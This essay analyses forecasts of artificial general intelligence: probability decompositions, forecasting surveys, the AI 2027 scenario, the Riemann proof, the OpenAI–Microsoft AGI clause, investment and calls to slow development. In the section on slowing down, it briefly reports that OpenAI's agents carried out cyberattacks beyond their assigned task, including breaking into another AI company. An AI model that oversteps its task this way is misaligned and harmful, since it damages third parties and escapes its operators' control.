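Suppose general intelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by 2031 if improving current methods can produce it, and a 5% chance if it can't. A sceptic who thinks there is a 20% chance that current methods can produce it gets an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%. An optimist who puts that chance at 70% gets about 50%. The values are only illustrative, but they show why even a firm sceptic can't rule out an early date. Of the sceptic's 18 percentage points, 14 come from the chance of being wrong about the methods.

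People with opposite beliefs can also arrive at the same number, so you can't tell from a date alone what a forecaster thinks of current methods. Someone who is nearly certain that current methods suffice (s = 0.9), but expects shortages of money and data to slow the work (f = 0.2), also gets about 18%. Someone who agrees with the sceptic about the methods, but thinks the missing ideas have an even chance of being found in time (g = 0.5), gets 54%, more than the optimist. Hassabis held a view of this kind in January 2026, when he expected the necessary breakthroughs within about a decade.

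### Guessing when a missing idea will turn up

g is the hardest of the three numbers to set because nobody knows how many ideas are missing. One approach is to look at how long other hard problems took, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did in 2018 in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*. He pointed out that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and that physicists first detected them in 2015, although Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967. He added that people had been saying for more than sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Brooks suspected that human-level AI was harder than either and would take hundreds of years.

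His examples are all slow ones, but fast ones are easy to find. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within days, and the first reactor was running nine years later.

A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a forecast without the need to choose examples. If something hasn't happened in *n* years of trying, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it happens in the next *m* years. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, so the chance for the next five years is 5/(70 + 5 + 1), or about 7%. But the rule gives every year equal weight, and far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. If the amount of research done each year doubles every five years, the next five years will contain about as much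 research as all of history so far. The rule gives roughly 50% if it is applied to the amount of research instead of the number of years. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson compared many versions of this calculation and settled on about 8% for AGI by 2036, though he considered anything from 1% to 18% reasonable.

Another approach is to guess the number of missing ideas and how often such ideas appear. If they appear at random, the chances of finding all of them within five years are:

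| Ideas missing | One idea every ten years on average | One idea every five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 9% | 26% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |

Someone who thinks one, two, three and "far too many" are equally likely would average each column and get about 12% and 24%. Both figures somewhat overstate g, because an idea takes time to become a product. For example, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later.

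Someone who expects AI systems to double the rate at which researchers find ideas could also use the right-hand column, though faster coding and testing alone might not double that rate.

Any value of g from 5% to 25% seems defensible. Raising g from 5% to 25% raises the sceptic's forecast from 18% to 34%, but the optimist's only from 50% to 56%. The people who most doubt current methods therefore have the most reason to explain how they chose g, but they seldom explain it.

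### One field, five dates

Changing the definition of AGI changes s, f and g together. The optimist who gave 50% might have been thinking of AI that can do most work at a computer. If AGI also has to do physical work, the same person might reduce s to 0.5, f to 0.4 and g to 0.03, which would lower the forecast to about 22%.

Published forecasts differ in the same way. The website Metaculus collects predictions from anyone who signs up and has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and for the first "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and Sarma and colleagues report its results for two milestones.

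| Question | What the machine must do | Middle forecast | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests that a typical graduate could pass | September 2027 | By October 2026 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass a long Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car | November 2030 | By October 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
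| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Late 2023 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Late 2023 |

The lowest bar is the one for weakly general AI. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

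- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

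It seems strange that leading models still have not met all of these criteria by late 2026. Part of the delay comes from how the criteria are worded. Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. In another way, the criteria are too easy. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a forum post about the question, argues that a developer could fine-tune one language model on these tasks and satisfy every condition without making the model more general.

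The question about the first general AI is much more demanding than the one about weakly general AI. According to a copy of its criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. Forecasting AI Futures, a blog that compares such questions, notes that the system must also have general robotic skills, such as the ability to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari. Users of the site that hosts both questions expect general AI about three years after weakly general AI. In October 2025 the gap was more than five years, with forecasts of October 2027 for the question posed by Anthony (2020) in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and June 2033 for the harder one.

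These medians should be read with caution. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 23 September 2026, but when the site showed that forecast, the date had already passed and the question was still open. Some users had presumably not updated their predictions. Users also gave a median of 28 months for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Added to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, the group's forecasts place superintelligence before general AI, so its members are probably not using either term consistently.

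The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is the middle year assuming that most of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists by 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the year by which AGI is more likely than not must be later. The definition is also very strict, because a machine that beat top professionals in all but one office job would not qualify.

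A 2023 survey by AI Impacts provides the clearest evidence that wording alone can change a forecast. It asked about 2,800 researchers when machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median answers were 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that full automation requires deployment as well as ability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. People may picture something harder when they read about whole occupations. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

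The answers also changed quickly. A year earlier, the corresponding dates had been 2060 and 2164. These surveys show what researchers believed at the time, but a median that moves by 13 or 48 years in one year can't be a precise forecast.

### What the 76% were asked

Sceptics often cite the survey for the March 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to yield AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports a sample of 475 AI researchers. About two thirds of them worked at universities, where researchers usually have less access to unreleased systems than company staff do.

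The question covered a narrower s than the formula does. "Scaling up" suggests larger networks, more data and more computing power. It does not clearly include new kinds of reinforcement learning, better use of memory, or the hundreds of small engineering changes that iterative improvement also covers. A respondent who thought larger networks would fail but ten years of engineering would succeed could reasonably have answered "unlikely". Respondents may also have differed on whether reasoning models counted as a current approach, since OpenAI had released its first one six months before the report came out.

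The 76% figure is a share of respondents, not the probability that current methods will fail. If those 76% put the chance of success at 20% and everyone else put it at 70%, the average would be 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.7, or about 32%. Because the question gave no date and did not ask about new ideas, the answers provide no information about f or g. The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers doubted the sufficiency claim in its simplest form in early 2025, but not that they expected AGI to be far away.

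### Optimists' predictions

Researchers have predicted since the field began that AI would soon match people. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

More recent optimists have often missed their deadlines too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small independent website, tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as a success, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were:

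- Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

One success in five is a poor record, but the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and counts a miss by six months the same as a miss by twenty years. Benjamin Todd, who argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, looks at the size of the misses in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic about the previous 18 months. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Together, the two findings suggest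 discounting the companies' dates but not ignoring them.

### Sceptics' predictions

Todd reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, with AI experts in between. Most forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that length in April. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% the following September. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

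The errors did not all go in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions with the results. The predictions were close on tests related to AI research. Forecasters predicted a score of 1.1 on one set of open-ended machine learning problems, and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88% and the result was 81%. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The large underestimates were mostly in mathematics and revenue.

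Brooks has done more than most sceptics to make himself accountable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many give only an earliest date. For example, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. He also predicted that the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models became famous at the start of that period, but they are a form of deep learning, so it is debatable whether he was right.

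"No earlier than" predictions need to be scored differently from predictions with a deadline. Someone who says every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be wrong only once. Counting correct predictions therefore favours sceptics until AGI arrives, however close it may be. It is fairer to compare the probabilities that people gave for intermediate steps, of which the Riemann Hypothesis is an unusually clear example.

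### Where forecasters had put the Riemann proof

In November 2025, the forecast on a Metaculus question about the Clay Mathematics Institute's remaining Millennium Prize problems was that the Riemann Hypothesis would be solved in December 2059. According to thezvi, the site's forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the proof appeared that November. Thirty-five days before the proof, Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Claude, when asked for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

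AI researchers had not expected it so soon either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of this importance was about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

People probably expected the proof earlier than Metaculus's 2035, since only 21 people had answered the question in November 2025 and, as thezvi points out, many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Unlikely events also sometimes happen, but bad luck is a poor explanation here because mathematicians and forecasters missed the autumn's other results in the same direction. Few people expected the proof in 2026 strongly enough to bet on it. One who did was Matt Schwartz, who won $200 from the mathematician Daniel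 Litt after betting at even odds in December 2024 that it would come by the end of 2026.

A forecast can be correct as worded and still miss what happened. In April 2026, traders using play money gave a 3% chance in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. They will probably be right, because the model that produced the proof belonged to Anthropic. In June, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. The question covers any Millennium Prize problem, but it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify because Alpöge provided guidance.

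Forecasters may have overcorrected after the proof. In 2018 Brooks had used the question of whether P equals NP as an example of a problem whose solution date no theoretical computer scientist would even guess. Within a week of the proof, the price on a real-money market implied that the chance of someone settling the question before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the market should have been above 5% before the proof, but that the jump was an overreaction.

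Anyone surprised by the proof has a reason to raise s, because the proof came from current methods under an expert's guidance, and a reason to raise f, because it came early. How far to raise them depends on whether mathematics is a good guide to fields where no program can check the answer.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the co-author Eli Lifland says that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The scenario is unusually easy to check because it includes numbers for each stage.

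In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. They later raised this to 75%, and by August their group, the AI Futures Project, put it at 70–90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but the company's valuation rose more slowly than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, a prediction the AI Futures Project accepts was wrong.

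Kokotajlo and his colleagues are grading their own predictions, and they chose which measures to include and how to average them. But they publish the individual predictions with the results, and few sceptics have offered forecasts as detailed. The progress described in their scenario, which seemed extreme to many people in 2025, was modestly faster than what happened in the first year and a half. Nobody can grade the scenario's boldest claims yet, because they concern 2027.

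### Kokotajlo's changing dates

News reports on Kokotajlo's own forecasts are often confused. In October 2026 Voss wrote that he had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 the previous January. Further down, the same article gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously. By the time it appeared, his group had published three updates with earlier dates:

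| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone because it must meet the same test for all of AI research. AGI, as the group uses the term in its charts, is harder still, since it must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In February Kokotajlo expected about one year between full automation of coding and superintelligence, which points to 2030 rather than 2034.

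The November change followed METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, the chance of such a speedup by then was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI that dominates top experts will arrive before 2028.

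They tried several methods of extrapolation, and most of the resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same METR estimate, and others use Anthropic's ratings of its own automation or its employees' reports of how much AI helps them. METR's estimate was very uncertain, and outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed. The most alarmed forecasts are not fully independent evidence either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the people making them belong to a small circle, and that many of them were reacting to the same report.

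Others who take the report seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger behind thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests even later dates.

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows the work. If a forecaster accepts their middle figure of 50% for expert-dominating AI before 2028, but also sees a 30% chance of a pause long enough to delay it past that date, their overall estimate should be 35%.

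## What follows from claiming that human-level systems are near

The right response to a forecast of human-level systems depends on both the forecast and the harm that would result from being wrong. Expecting these systems too early hurts different people than expecting them too late.

If influential people claim that AGI is near and it isn't, investors can lose money on data centres that nobody needs yet. Governments can write laws for hypothetical machines while neglecting existing ones. Money and talented people leave other research for AI. Forecasters also lose credibility, which does the most damage if a later warning is correct. For example, a government that acts only if it sees at least a 10% chance of AGI would not act on a sound forecast of 18% if earlier false alarms led it to halve that figure to 9%.

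If influential people deny that AGI is near and it is, everyone loses time to prepare. Passing laws, retraining workers and replacing vulnerable software all take years. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. People who make wrong claims about how near AGI is suffer little of the harm themselves. A sceptical professor who is wrong loses some reputation, while someone who trained for a job that no longer exists loses an income. Company heads who exaggerate can often keep the money they raised.

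### When sceptics and optimists should agree

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 10 units if AGI arrived by 2031. The expected benefit is 10 times the probability of AGI by then, so preparing is worthwhile if that probability is above 10%. The sceptic who put it at 18% expects a net gain of 0.8 units, and the optimist who put it at 50% expects a net gain of 4. Both should therefore prepare, even though they disagree about current methods.

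Hiring government staff who can test AI systems might be a measure of this kind. Other measures may work less well or do damage of their own:

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if AGI arrives | Worthwhile above | Sceptic's expected gain (18%) | Optimist's expected gain (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.8 | 4 |
| Cheap but weak | 1 | 3 | 33% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective but harmful | 4 | 10 | 40% | −2.2 | 1 |

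A long halt to AI development could belong in the last row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, a halt would lead to avoidable deaths whether or not AGI was near.

People might also do better to wait for a clear sign that AGI is coming before preparing. If such a sign always came in time, the sceptic would prepare only in the 18% of cases where it was needed, and the expected gain would rise from 0.8 to 0.18 × 9 ≈ 1.6. If the sign came in time in only half of those cases, waiting would be no better than acting now. The optimist should wait only if the sign would come in time about nine times in ten. So part of the disagreement about preparing is about how much warning there will be.

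The 2023 open letter, which asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, illustrates why a pause may be more useful later. Amodei did not sign it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him explaining that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Researchers who want to study dangerous behaviour would have learned less from six months with those models than with the models of 2026. A signatory could answer that practising a pause in 2023 would have made it easier for companies to slow down later.

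The example also depends on everyone accepting the figure of 10. If the loss is 1,000, preparing is worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, and almost any measure would count as worthwhile. That should make people suspicious of the calculation, because a speculative harm from the measure itself could be just as large. For example, a country that slowed down alone might let a worse government gain control of the technology.

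Some choices are also hard to take back. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate then removed the provision. Had it become law, states could not have regulated AI in response to what they learned during those years. A company that publishes a model's weights can't retrieve the copies. When the probability is uncertain, reversible measures deserve some preference over irreversible ones.

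### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording from 2019 onward, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end at AGI, but OpenAI's charter gave no practical way to tell when AGI had been reached. According to documents reported by The Information in 2024, the two companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, so a narrow product that sold extremely well might have passed.

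OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived, so the companies had already replaced AGI with a date as the limit on those rights.

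In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. The terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states this directly. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

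The immediate reason for the change was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon. But the change also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with Astra. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's share of the revenue would have depended on the panel's decision. By September 2026, OpenAI could use the term without any contractual consequence.

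### Spending on data centres

Investors have also acted on claims that AGI is near. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank helped announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States, and said at the event that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend about $760 billion in 2026.

Such spending can pay off without AGI if enough people buy ordinary AI products, but the revenue has to come before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. If all $760 billion bought equipment that lasted five years, the companies would need to earn about $150 billion a year from it, after running costs, to recover that one year's spending. Chips bought for a surge of demand in 2029 will be obsolete if the surge comes in 2039, so an investor who is right that AGI is coming can still lose money by expecting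 it too early.

Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects the sell-off of 5 November with votes against data centres two days earlier. The S&P 500 dropped 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that smaller companies that rent out computing power were hit especially hard, because higher interest rates had already made it difficult for them to raise money. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, one of these companies, reached a record.

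On Friday 20 November the Nasdaq index fell another 5.28%, wiping out its gains for the year. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) attributes the month's falls to the votes, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, rising debt and doubts about profits. Anthropic had raised $91 billion on the stock market the day before the fall, and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof that Friday. Share prices are evidently a poor measure of what AI can do, but the fall shows that people can lose a lot of money even while the technology improves quickly.

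The votes could in turn affect when AGI arrives. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction might put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to be added in the United States in 2028. If that capacity were delayed, a forecast that assumes steadily growing computing power would need a later date.

### The calls to slow down

In January, Amodei published a 20,000-word warning about AI's risks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) valued the essay's remedies more than its warnings. In September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He hoped developers would have "an extra year or two before models reach critical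 levels of capability" to make their models safer (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026).

His plan had three steps:

- outside evaluators with the same access as employees
- common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with China

Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports.

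Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the proposals include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposes a full pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI thinks nothing in Amodei's proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

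Only the first of Amodei's two reasons depends on timing, since an extra year is worth much more if critical abilities are two years away than if they are thirty. The second concerns an attack that had already happened.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, though he believes Amodei is sincere. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while those paid the same will depend on money from the company's backers.

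### Whether the claim serves those who make it

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender object to talk of AGI in general, arguing that the term has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their own financial arrangements. One of their examples is the $100 billion test in the Microsoft agreement.

Hanna and Bender think the vagueness of the term "AGI" is useful to the industry. It lets people go from describing a program that predicts words to promising one that will solve homelessness or climate change, so present problems seem like ones AI will fix. If AGI is about to bring abundance, spending on other research and on public services seems less urgent, and regulation looks like an obstacle. They connect such promises with Stargate and the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In their view, fear of AGI has a similar effect, because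 it too presents the technology as immensely powerful and draws attention away from harms that companies are causing now. They suggest asking anyone who promotes or warns of AGI which social or political problems they want to cover up.

This argument explains why executives would say that AGI is near even if it weren't. It doesn't show that they are wrong. Suppose they would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Someone who starts with a probability of 20% and hears the claim should raise it to

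(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%

The claim is therefore almost no evidence that human-level systems are near, but it isn't evidence that they are far off. Better evidence would be something that the speaker's interest can't explain, such as a proof that anyone can check. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company raises money from people who believe language models are the wrong approach, but that doesn't refute his arguments.

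Actions that require the speaker to give something up are better evidence than words. Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

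Hanna and Bender have a stronger argument when they ask people to pay attention to existing systems. OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company in July, two months before anyone suggested that Astra might be an AGI. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. A government that waits for agreement about AGI will respond too late to harms like these. But these incidents also count against the view that warnings about powerful AI are mainly a distraction, because some of what people warned about has begun to happen.

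### Why a milestone might change little

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would tell policymakers to pay little attention to AGI even if the people announcing it had nothing to gain. In a 2025 essay, "AGI is not a milestone", they argue that no level of AI ability will suddenly transform the economy. Companies first have to turn an ability into reliable products, then customers have to adopt them, and organisations and laws have to change. Factory owners, for example, had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their factories.

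Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose arrival was obvious from its explosion and changed military planning at once. A hospital would not learn what to buy from an announcement of AGI, nor would a regulator learn what to forbid. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power. The damage a capable system can do depends on what people allow it to control, and policymakers can influence that without knowing whether the system is an AGI.

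In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management emphasises physical limits. He cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Mukunda argues that intelligence is most valuable where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and programming. It may take years to learn whether a new cancer treatment works, and a cleverer researcher can choose better experiments but can't make patients respond sooner. He expects AI's further gains to be worth less as it moves into fields with slower feedback.

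Amodei accepts part of this. In the 2024 essay quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But in the same essay he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He and Mukunda agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how much they will slow progress.

The Manhattan Project supports Mukunda less than the 4% suggests, because that figure measures cost rather than delay. Construction of the main plants began in 1943, and the first test took place in July 1945. AGI would still matter to governments if it faced a bottleneck that took money and two or three years to remove.

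Slow adoption also limits benefits more than it limits some harms. A hospital has to test an AI system, train its staff and consider who is liable for mistakes. A criminal who uses the same system to break into the hospital's computers doesn't have to do any of that. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too and that society should concentrate on becoming more resilient. This is sensible, but defenders are often the slow adopters. Their argument about slow adoption is strongest against forecasts of sudden prosperity or mass unemployment, and weaker against warnings about attacks that spread through software.

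### Rules based on measured abilities

Governments could avoid the argument about AGI by tying rules to particular abilities. A law might require stronger security for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help, and extra checks on any model that can do most of an AI company's research. Sceptics and optimists could both support such a law, since sceptics would expect it to apply rarely. A false alarm would also burden companies less, because they would have to comply only once a model had one of these abilities.

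This approach depends on measuring the right things in time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They worry that approval based on weak tests would let companies continue dangerously with official backing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports required risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company could not game. Test results can be unclear even when nobody games them. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games depending on the software around it, so a legal threshold of 80% would have had to specify the software too.

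A list of abilities also leaves out whatever its writers did not think of. It is little help with effects that come from breadth, such as a single company doing the work of many professions, when no single ability crosses a threshold. The idea of AGI is vague, but it at least directs attention to those effects.

Some preparations also take so long that starting them after a test gives a warning would be too late. In early December 2026, thezvi reported that the American government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid change to post-quantum cryptography (codes designed to resist quantum computers) after recent advances whose details were still unclear. Organisations could start changing over because the American standards agency had asked for designs in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. It had begun that work without knowing when, or whether, anyone would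 build a quantum computer able to break the old codes.
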